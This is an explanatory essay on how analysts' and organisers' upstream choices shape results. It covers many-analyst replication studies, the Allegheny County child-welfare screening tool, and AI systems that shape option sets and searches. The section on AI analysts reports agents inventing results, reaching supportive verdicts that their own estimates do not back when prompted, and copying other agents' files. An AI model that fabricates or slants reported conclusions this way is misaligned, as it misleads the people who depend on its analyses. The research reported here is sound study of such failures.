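In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about market quality on the same data. Estimates varied between teams by about as much as the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. They called this variation between teams "nonstandard errors". *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the project took 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

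### Is ordinary research this fragile?

Organisers may pick questions they expect analysts to disagree on. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They chose one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

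About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Fewer reproduced the size of the effect, with 34% coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original figure and 57% within 0.20. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. Reanalyses supported conclusions from experiments more often than those from observational data, where an analyst usually has more choices to make. The analysts could read the original studies, which may have led some to follow the published method and others to avoid it.

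*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports a project with 375 co-authors that reproduced the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals and then varied them. Of the statistically significant estimates, 72% stayed significant with the same sign, and the median reproduced effect was 99% of the published one. More experienced teams found less robustness, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to inexperience.

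### Economists who did the same task three times

None of these projects separates the stages of an analysis. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) does so by giving 146 research teams the same task three times, with less freedom each time. The teams used a large government survey to estimate whether a US programme called DACA made eligible people born in Mexico more likely to work full-time. From 2012, DACA gave work permits and temporary protection from deportation to some immigrants who had arrived as children.

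In the first task, teams could use any research design. In the second, the organisers defined the eligible group and a comparison group, and told teams to compare how full-time work had changed in each. The third task kept that design but supplied a cleaned dataset with the groups already marked. The table shows effects in percentage points. The figures in its first three rows give more weight to more precise estimates.

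| | Free choice | Fixed design | Fixed design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Width of that range | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Middle half of sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |
| Statistically significant results | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Specifying the design made the sample sizes much more alike, but the estimates varied more. Huntington-Klein and Portner trace this mainly to teams that didn't follow the definition of the eligible group exactly. Teams that did follow it tended to find larger effects, close to the later results from the cleaned data, while the rest stayed near the results of the first task. The paper's table shows that only 47 of 145 teams fully matched the definition, though its text gives 20–25%. Some errors were small, such as including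 people who arrived at 16 when the rule required arrival before 16. A few teams mistakenly selected people who had not served in the military instead of veterans, probably because they misread a survey code.

Supplying cleaned data then cut the width of the middle range by 40%. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from data preparation, which readers and journal reviewers seldom examine. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant. Extreme results also persisted. With the same cleaned data, one team reported that DACA had lowered full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another reported an increase of 65 points.

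Teams submitted 333 different sets of control variables, the other facts about people that an analysis adjusts for. Which variables they included made little difference to the average effect, even though economists usually argue about such choices. How they included a variable could matter more. Analyses that treated age as a straight-line trend found an average effect of 5.8 points, compared with 2.4 for those that estimated a separate level for each age. The researchers' backgrounds didn't predict their results, and peer review between tasks had no detectable effect, though revising was optional and most teams chose not to revise.

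The organisers also had considerable influence. The median effect nearly doubled between the first task and the third, as their definition of who to compare replaced the teams' definitions. Part of the change may have come from the first set of instructions, which mistakenly left out DACA's education requirement. If the benefits office gave all its analysts one definition and one cleaned dataset, they would probably agree more, and whoever prepared the dataset would have more influence over what they agreed on.

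### Mistakes and different questions

Critics object that much of the spread in these studies isn't disagreement between defensible methods. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the immigration study tested several hypotheses at once. Teams could choose between at least two measures of immigration and six areas of policy, from pensions to housing, and immigration might well affect support for policies in one area and not another. Engzell also points out that much of the variation was between estimates from the same team, and that most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study whose data the teams used. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis.

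Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl made a similar criticism of the red-card study in 2021, and Huntington-Klein and Portner designed their second task partly in response. Their results support the critics' point about mistakes, since many teams failed to apply a written definition. But lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the spread in general. In Aczel and colleagues' project, analysts who rated their own expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result. Analyses that peer evaluators rated high in quality were also no more likely to confirm the original conclusion than those rated medium.

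A measure of upstream influence should include differences that arise because analysts made mistakes or answered different questions, although a study of whether competent experts can reasonably disagree should exclude them. If a director cancels the reminder letters because an analyst misread a code, another analyst's report would still have led to a different decision.

### AI analysts and the person who writes the prompt

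An AI agent can now carry out a whole analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report, so researchers can run thousands of analyses and change one condition at a time. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, including the red-card data, with four language models. They specified the exact quantity to estimate so that every agent would answer the same question. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

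The remaining analyses still disagreed. Some valid runs found that people who watch more television news hold political views that fit their ideology more closely, while others found the opposite. The conclusions depended on the model and on the persona that the researchers assigned in the prompt. The sceptical persona was told that the hypothesis was implausible, for instance, while the most extreme persona was encouraged to keep trying analyses until one supported it. The share of runs that reported support for the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the most extreme persona's runs and 21% of the sceptical persona's, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

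Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. Telling the agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When explicitly told to look for supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its reports, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A manager could check the numbers in such a report and find them all correct, but would need to see the prompt to learn why the conclusion didn't follow from them.

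### When the analysts share a choice

Agreement between AI analysts can also mislead. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the trading records of a large American stock fund and six hypotheses close to those in the finance study. One hypothesis was about how trading volume changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true because the share price rose. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variance between agents.

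The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. Many revised their work, and 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. In the last stage, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread fell by 80–99%, largely because they copied. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either change. In trial runs that did not strictly separate the agents, they had found and copied one another's files.

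Disagreement that existed before copying is still visible in the earlier reports, but a preference that all the agents share from the start leaves no such record. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 Codex agents on the same task, 34 counted shares, and the middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points instead of 10.7. Someone who used only Codex would see near agreement and might never learn that trading in dollars had grown. All 150 Claude agents also chose the same method, fitting a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend.

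It is unclear how often this happens. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 per human team. But when the two agents combined the six policy areas into one scale, both departed from human practice in the same direction. So varied analyses can still share an important choice. Using models from several companies should help, since they tend to analyze data differently, as the Codex results show.

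An organisation can ask agents to list the choices instead of waiting for them to disagree. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent proposes options for reanalysing a published paper, a second rates each option's validity, a third runs the combinations and a fourth checks the code. They tested this form of multiverse analysis on ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The share of analyses that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of a published result ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

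These percentages depend heavily on the agent that rates the options. In three papers, that agent rated the original researchers' own main choice invalid. Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automatic verdicts, because agents make mistakes and researchers may reasonably disagree about which alternatives deserve weight. The percentages also omit any option that no agent proposes, even if many human analysts would have chosen it.

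## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, stage by stage

Since August 2016, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. The tool covers reports that the county can choose whether to investigate, such as those about less severe neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. A call screener gathers information, looks at the tool's score and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

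County officials decided which problem to work on before anyone built a model. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county asked in 2014 for proposals on how to make better use of its records, and in mid-2015 it chose the hotline as the most promising place to start. It could instead have asked which families would benefit most from help with rent or childcare.

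Staff can close a report, investigate it, or visit the family before choosing between the two. When the county introduced the tool, it also changed the rule for visits. Staff had previously had to visit before closing any report that involved a child aged 6 or younger, and the new rule lowered that age to 3. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) notes that children aged 4 to 6 whose reports staff closed then became slightly more likely to be reported again. Staff no longer had to visit these children before closing a report, so the rule change may have affected them regardless of their scores.

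### Foster care as the target

The county wanted to identify children at risk of serious harm, but it had too few cases to train a model on. Among the children in reports from April 2010 to February 2015, the developers found only 21 who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days after a report. They therefore trained models on two substitute outcomes. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if staff investigated, and the other whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff did not. The screen showed whichever score was higher.

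The second version of the tool, from November 2018, stopped predicting whether a family would be reported again. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that a high score on that model could simply reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept phoning the hotline. New reports were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, and staff often thought that the high-scoring cases did not need investigating. Dropping this prediction could therefore have moved a family in a custody dispute from a high score to a low one without any change at home.

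Entry into foster care is also a decision by officials, so a model that predicts it may partly predict how the system behaves. The county responds that a judge orders each removal after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. Investigators also don't see the score. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects in its audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, that the tool can still influence removals because it influences who gets investigated. Those removals can then count as evidence that the prediction was right.

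The developers also compared the scores with hospital records. With the second version of the tool, the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. As a check, they tested whether the scores were also linked to cancer, which should have nothing to do with neglect. For children overall, the link was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. But among children who were not Black, the odds were 1.68 times as high for cancer and 1.60 times as high for abusive injury. For those children, the score may partly reflect poor health or how often a family uses the hospital, as well as danger at home.

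### "Rather arbitrary" cutoffs for the variables

The developers of the first version had more than 800 variables about each child and the other people named in a report, from past referrals to months in the county jail. They reduced these in two steps:

1. They estimated a model on all 76,964 records and dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. A t-ratio is a variable's estimated weight divided by the uncertainty in that estimate, so a higher one is clearer evidence that the variable helps to predict the outcome.
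2. They re-estimated the model on 50 random samples, each 30% of the data, and kept only variables with t-ratios above 2.2.

This left 112 variables. In footnotes, the developers call both cutoffs "rather arbitrary" and say they chose them after trying higher and lower values. If a record of a parent's mental health treatment had a t-ratio of 2.1, it would not affect anyone's score with a cutoff of 2.2, but it could affect every family with such a record with a cutoff of 2.0. The ACLU argues that choices like this are policy decisions, even though the developers treated them as technical. However, any one variable may have little practical effect, because others often contain much of the same information.

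For the second version, the developers compared four types of model using the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three of the models had AUCs of 0.758, 0.760 and 0.763. The county chose LASSO, which had an AUC of 0.760, partly because staff could more easily install it and check it for errors. The choice between these similarly accurate models still mattered to individual families, because the three would have flagged between 23.8% and 26.2% of reports as high risk and would not all have flagged the same families.

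The ACLU's audit tested a different choice by retraining the model without data on juvenile probation, the court supervision of young offenders. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means the model would put about two fewer of every 1,000 random pairs of children in the right order. But among families with a probation record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. This change affected Black families more, since 27% of Black households in the data had such a record, compared with 9% of others. AUC is an average over all pairs, so it could hide a larger loss of accuracy for a small group of children. But the developers had trained the model to maximise AUC, and by that measure they had little reason to include the probation data.

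People outside the development team also influenced the model. Officials changed how they classified mental health diagnoses, so some variables in the first version became much more or less common than they had been in the training data. The officials were presumably not thinking about the hotline, but the change affected scores until the team removed most of these variables. At the request of call screeners, the second version took account of what the caller had alleged, which the developers had originally left out because they thought staff could judge it better themselves.

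### One score for the whole household

The model estimates each child's probability of entering foster care. The developers ranked these probabilities in data from 2010 to 2014 and divided them into 20 equal groups, so each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the children in that data. A score of 20 means that a child's probability would have been in the top 5% in that period. About 55% of the children who scored 20 in the second version's test data entered foster care within two years.

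The screen shows only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it. In an ACLU example, a family's three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the 5-year-old, but the family counts as high risk because of the 15-year-old's score. The county says it considers everyone because staff must assess all the children named in a report, and because the choice of which child to record as the victim is somewhat arbitrary. Staff could still assess them all if the screen showed three separate scores.

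Using the highest score in the household classifies more families as high risk. The developers divided the scale so that only 15% of children score 18 or above, but about 24% of reports qualify as high risk. The ACLU calculated that under this household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households in the development data would have been high risk. Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so household size does not explain the difference. When the ACLU compared children's individual scores, similar proportions of Black children and other children received each score except 1 and 20.

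### Defaults at both ends of the scale

The score by itself doesn't decide anything, but the county has attached defaults to it. These have changed over time:

| From | Investigate by default | Close by default |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Foster-care score of 18 or above | None |
| November 2018 | Score of 18 or above, with a child under 16 | Score of 10 or below, with all children at least 12 |
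| October 2019 | No change | Score of 12 or below, with all children at least 7 |

Some descriptions of the rule also count 16-year-olds. The county originally called the first default a "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could always override it if they recorded a reason. The county chose the threshold to include as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible. By the earlier reasoning about thresholds, that aim implies that missing such a child is much worse than an unnecessary investigation.

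The October 2019 change shows how a small edit can change the default for a report. Previously, staff alone decided how to handle a report about an 8-year-old who scored 11, but after the change it would be closed unless a supervisor intervened. When a default applies, staff also see a label instead of the score, so a household that scored 18 looks the same as one that scored 20.

The 2019 rules were still in force in April 2024, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. At the end of October 2026, the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool as in use and announced no change to the model or the defaults.

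### How staff responded

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 61% of the "mandatory" reports and closed the rest. They also investigated 31% of low-scoring reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained that many of the closed high-risk reports involved older children and allegations that did not seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. The model gave these children high scores because of their long histories with child welfare and other services. Hospital data suggested that they did face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, so the department proposed finding ways to help them outside the child protection system. Staff may have made many of the overrides because they lacked a suitable option, rather than because they disagreed about the risk.

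Staff also made judgements before they had a score. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of people and calls were rising, they began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious piles. Some reports in the last pile turned out to be high risk when staff ran the tool a week or two later. Managers found out partly by luck, then gave staff extra support and began monitoring how long each step took. A count of overrides would not have revealed the problem, because the sorting affected how long a child waited even if staff later followed the default.

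The department wrote in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach. The figures for the following year look very different. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with reports from October 2019 to October 2020. They calculated the scores that the later model would have given the earlier reports. The table gives the percentage of cases that staff investigated, with each child in a report counted separately. The adjusted figures allow for differences in children's ages, histories and other characteristics.

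| Group | Before the tool | 2019–20 | Before, adjusted | 2019–20, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate by default | 50.8% | 81.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| High score, no default | 51.9% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Medium score, no default | 46.5% | 40.0% | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| Low score, no default | 36.3% | 26.9% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Close by default | 31.3% | 19.5% | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| All cases | 45.4% | 49.7% | 46.6% | 48.3% |

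Staff closed 928 of the 5,113 cases in the top group, an override rate of 18%. Supervisors therefore still used their discretion, but the override rate does not measure how much had changed since the county introduced the tool. If staff had continued to investigate 50.8% of the group, they would have investigated about 1,590 fewer cases, or about 1,090 fewer using the adjusted figures. Both differences are larger than the 928 overrides.

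Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of other policy changes, or know what would have happened without COVID-19. One especially relevant change affected new reports about families who already had an open case. Before September 2017, staff usually closed these reports, but from July 2019 they fully investigated most of them. Families with open cases may well have high scores, so some of the rise could have happened without the tool. The adjusted figures account for open cases only imperfectly. For later outcomes, the evaluators could compare reports that involve the tool with abuse reports, which don't. That comparison doesn't help here because the county must investigate every abuse report.

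The second row of the table is some evidence that the default itself mattered. Cases with high scores but no default were investigated about as often as before, while the rate for cases with a default rose sharply. The pandemic could explain this only if it affected one group much more than the other. But the two groups also differ in risk, and the first version's default had produced a rate of only 61%, so a default alone can't explain a rate of 82%. The new label, the revised model and efforts in 2019 to produce scores sooner may all have contributed.

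### Why published override rates differ

The county's 2024 review cites a 2018 study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of "mandatory" investigations. The 2019 FAQ's figures imply an override rate of 37% for the tool's first full year and 39% for the two years to November 2018. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures give 18% for 2019–20.

Part of the difference is real, since staff followed the later default more often. But the sources also cover different versions of the model and count cases differently. The department's rates are for reports, while the later evaluation counts a report about three children as three cases and groups reports made within 14 days of each other. These differences don't fully explain the gap between a quarter and 37%, because both figures concern the first version. The review gives no dates for the lower figure.

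The override rate also depends on which cases are counted. In 2019–20, staff investigated 339 of the 1,741 cases they were supposed to close by default, an override rate of 19.5%. Across both defaults, staff overrode 1,267 of 6,854 cases, or 18.5%. Dividing the same overrides by all 20,114 cases gives 6.3%, but most of those cases had no default to override.

### What call screeners knew

In the tool's first year, a technical fault showed staff the wrong scores for some families, which made it possible to test whether staff simply followed the score on the screen. According to the county's review, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff decisions about these families matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Screeners had heard the allegation and could look up many of the same records themselves, so they had other ways to notice risk.

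The study is good evidence against blind obedience, but it covers the period before the 2018 labels and the default of closing low-risk reports. It also doesn't show that the score had no effect. Decisions corresponded more closely to children's risk of entering foster care after the tool was introduced.

Screeners had less insight into how the tool worked. In a February 2017 survey, 94% said they understood what the score predicted, and 89% said they understood the data behind it. But in a study published in 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners and found that they did not know which facts the tool used or how much each one counted. Some screeners changed the details of a report slightly and reran the tool to see the effect on the score. Some also felt pressure to follow the recommendation, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

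A screener who did not know what went into the score would struggle to object to the juvenile-probation data. Screeners also felt that the county gave little weight to their feedback, although it had added the allegation to the model at their request.

### Did racial gaps grow or shrink?

The ACLU's audit found that the tool would label Black households high risk more often. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) found that racial gaps narrowed after the county began using it, compared with changes among reports that did not involve the tool. According to the county's review of their results, the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children with the highest scores fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among the children investigated, the gap in rates of removal from home fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

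Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found something similar for the highest-risk group. Before the tool, staff investigated Black children at an adjusted rate 7.1 percentage points higher than the rate for White children, but in 2019–20 the rate for Black children was 0.7 points lower. Across all cases, the adjusted gap fell from 5.0 points to 3.4, although that change could be due to chance.

The same evaluation's unadjusted figures show the opposite trend. The share of White children's cases that staff investigated rose from 42.2% to 43.2%, while the share for Black children rose from 49.0% to 56.6%, so the gap doubled from 6.7 points to 13.5. The adjusted figures compare children with similar scores and histories, whereas the unadjusted ones also reflect how many children in each group had high scores.

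Staff can treat children with the same score equally while the overall racial gap in investigations widens, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that 33% of Black families and 20% of other families are high risk. At first, staff investigate 50% of high-risk families and 40% of the rest, regardless of race, so they investigate about 43% of Black families and 42% of other families. A new default then raises the rate for high-risk families to 80%, and staff cut the rate for the rest to 35%. Staff now investigate about 50% of Black families and 44% of other families, so the gap grows from about 1 percentage point to 6. The ACLU's concern about who gets a high score is therefore compatible with the finding that staff treat people with the same score more equally.

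Overrides can narrow the gap as well. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (not the group that studied the county's housing tool) compared screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the tool. According to the ACLU's summary, they found that screeners' interventions reduced racial disparities in investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made before it existed, so the two findings are compatible.

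In 2022, the Associated Press examined the tool's effect on racial disparities. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said that several points in the article were inaccurate, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had also published a response to errors in an AP report about their work.

A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, is less vulnerable to other policies changing at the same time. The county's review reports that the tool halved the racial gap in investigations. But this result depends on the county's model and rules, and equal rates are not always the right goal. As Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out, nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group, so a narrower gap could mean that the county is missing more children in one of them.

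## AI that supplies the options, the wording and the questions

County officials gave staff at the Allegheny County hotline three possible responses to a report, and staff chose among them. People now often ask an AI system to list their options, and many also let one finish their sentences or suggest what to search for. The system can then affect the outcome before anyone receives a recommendation.

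### Three options out of ten

An option set is the alternatives people actually consider when they make a choice. Suppose the manager of the benefits office wants to reduce overpayments, and there are ten ways to do it, from a simpler claim form to more home visits. An assistant, either a colleague or an AI system, gives the manager a shortlist of three. The manager would rank all ten from 1 (best) to 10 if given the full list, but sees only these three and picks the best of them.

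The manager's favourite is on 36 of the 120 possible shortlists, so an assistant who drew three options at random would leave it out 70% of the time. An assistant who knew the manager's ranking could get any option adopted, except the bottom two, by listing it with two options the manager ranks lower. Option 5, for instance, would win against any two options from 6 to 10. In each case the manager chooses freely and really does prefer the winner to the other two options on the list.

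This is agenda control with a list instead of a single proposal. The manager could ask what else the assistant considered, but has little reason to if all three options look sensible. A longer list may not help. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can have plenty of options and still lack a meaningful choice if a system has already settled which futures look realistic or responsible to them. Ji is concerned with decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career, where people are still working out what they want.

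### Fewer options, or the same ones for everyone

An AI system can narrow one person's options or make many people's options more alike, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the managers of 100 offices each think of three ways to reduce overpayments, and their lists contain 30 different ideas in total. If they instead ask an AI system that gives them all the same six ideas, each manager has twice as many options, but the 100 offices together are considering 6 ideas rather than 30. A system that tailored its advice to each office's past practice could keep the offices different from one another while showing each manager only variations on what that office already did.

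*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects when AI agents choose for people. In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a person had followed, with up to 50 pairs for each of 1,000 Americans. A generic agent received no information about the person, while a personalised one received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the agents' choices with random picks from the same pairs, which represent the person's tastes without any agent.

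In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which contained 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents then chose the same number for each person. This time the personalised agent had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations.

The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the human baseline, in standard deviations. Distinctiveness is higher when the chosen items are less popular. Topical variety is higher when one person's items are spread more evenly across categories. The last row gives a second measure of variety, based on the personalities of each page's followers in the first study and on how different the items were from one another in the second.

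| | Generic agent, study 1 | Personalised agent, study 1 | Generic agent, study 2 | Personalised agent, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical variety | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents chose more popular items than people did in both studies, and the effect was very large in the second. If everybody used one, people's choices would become more alike. Personalisation reduced this shift towards popular items in the first study and reversed it in the second, where personalised agents chose less popular items than people did. But personalised agents also tended to narrow each person's range of choices, while generic agents widened it in the second study. The abstract describes the second study as replicating the first, which is only partly true.

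People with unusual tastes did not necessarily get unusual choices from their agents. The agents reflected differences in taste much better when they had the person's actual choices from the same catalogue, but that information also made the agents' choices less distinctive and less varied overall.

The researchers also showed some people the catalogue in random order and others the catalogue sorted by a generic or personalised version of ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. People who can look through all 150 films may therefore resist a ranking fairly well, but someone facing thousands of search results can't look through them all. People also lose that protection when they hand the whole choice to an agent.

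### Better ideas that resemble one another

Suppose ten caseworkers each propose a way to reduce overpayments, and the manager rates the proposals out of 10. Without AI they score 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 9. With AI, all ten submit much the same idea, which scores 7. Nine caseworkers score higher and the average rises from 5 to 7, but the best score falls from 9 to 7. The manager is worse off, because she needs only one good idea. If the caseworkers were each writing a letter to a claimant, the manager would care about the average instead, and the AI would have helped.

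Several experiments in 2024 found this combination of individual gain and collective loss. In the best known, which *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as essays by GPT-4 did. The gain for individuals is less certain with pictures. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less original and less varied designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid.

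*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers the most extreme result, from a reanalysis of an earlier experiment on toy design. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unique, meaning that they did not overlap in meaning with any other idea, compared with 100% of the human ideas. *Epitome* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment in Chinese and found that similarity between the AI-assisted stories rose by 9–11%, and that the least creative writers benefited most from the help.

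Newer experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends on who has the first idea. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI refining their own ideas. Starting from the AI's ideas reduced the variety of the whole collection, while using AI for refinement preserved it. Yet the AI's ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings, so writers who wanted a good score had a reason to use them. The exception was non-native speakers who worked in their native language, who improved both their own ratings and the variety of the collection.

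*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety falls as more of a population works with the same agent. More varied agents and more detailed interaction between person and agent helped preserve it.

### An AI that misreads the menu

An AI system can also change the option set by misunderstanding it. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model this mathematically. A person gives the AI a menu *S*. The AI interprets it as another menu, *I*(*S*), and recommends the option in *I*(*S*) that it ranks highest. The person sees the recommendation but not *I*(*S*). The model's one restriction is that the AI must preserve the relation between a smaller menu and a larger one that contains it:

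if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *I*(*S*) ⊆ *I*(*T*).

In one of their examples, applied to the benefits office, staff and the AI agree that a phone call is the best check, then a letter, then a home visit. But the AI takes "phone call" to mean a letter, "letter" to mean a home visit, and "home visit" to mean a phone call.

| Menu from staff | Menu as the AI interprets it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call, letter | Letter, home visit | Letter |
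| Letter, home visit | Home visit, phone call | Phone call |
| Phone call, home visit | Letter, phone call | Phone call |

In the first row, the AI recommends the letter, although it and the staff both prefer a phone call. In the second, it recommends something that isn't on the menu. Only the second mistake is obvious. Staff who saw the first might conclude that the AI preferred letters and try to correct its preferences, when in fact it had misread the menu.

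Staff could discover this fault by offering one option at a time. Given only "letter", the AI would recommend a home visit. Kops and Tsakas prove that one-option menus reveal the AI's whole interpretation if the AI also treats one menu as part of another only when it really is.

Without that extra condition, recommendations are weaker evidence of how the AI ranks the options. Suppose the AI recommends a letter from a short menu and a phone call from a longer menu that contains the short one. The letter must still have been on the longer menu as the AI interpreted it, so the AI ranks the phone call above the letter. If no such pair of menus links two options, directly or through a chain of other options, their ranking stays unknown. So an AI could make every recommendation a person would want while ranking some options differently from that person.

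This theory has no experimental test. It also assumes that an AI gives one fixed recommendation for each menu, but a language model can answer the same request differently on different days.

A similar misreading can happen in query rewriting, where software replaces the user's request with its own search terms. Rewriting can help, for instance by adding the technical name for something the user described in everyday words, but it also determines which documents the system can find. In another of Kops and Tsakas's examples, a person asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The AI interprets "economics" broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal. The user can spot this mistake from the journal's name. If the AI had interpreted the term too narrowly, the user would have received an economics paper and had no sign that the search had excluded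 better ones.

### Suggested searches

Search engines also influence the question itself. As someone types, autocomplete suggests ways to complete the query. According to *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026), Google bases these suggestions mainly on earlier searches about the same topic from similar locations, but outsiders don't know exactly how it filters them. The suggestions therefore pass on other people's questions, and organised groups can manipulate them by submitting searches in bulk. People mostly use suggestions to save time, or when they aren't yet sure what they want to know.

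*From Tool to Teacher* (2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to become vegan, who may get suggestions such as "why veganism is bad". Similarly, a benefit claimant who types "benefit overpayment" might see a suggestion about prosecution and never look up whether the office owes them money.

The psychologist Robert Epstein has made the boldest claims about search suggestions. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reports randomised experiments on whether suggestions can change opinions and voting preferences. Epstein wrote in ProMarket that manipulated suggestions could turn a 50/50 split among undecided people into 90/10 after a single search, without anyone noticing. According to *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, this works because negative words attract far more clicks than neutral or positive ones, so removing negative suggestions about one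 candidate will send fewer people to unfavourable pages about that candidate.

The mechanism is plausible, but the 90/10 figure describes undecided people in an experiment designed to manipulate them. Voters outside the laboratory have other sources of information, and many already hold an opinion. Epstein has accused Google of suppressing negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton in 2016, but the experiments can't show whether any search company has done this.

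### Writing with an opinionated assistant

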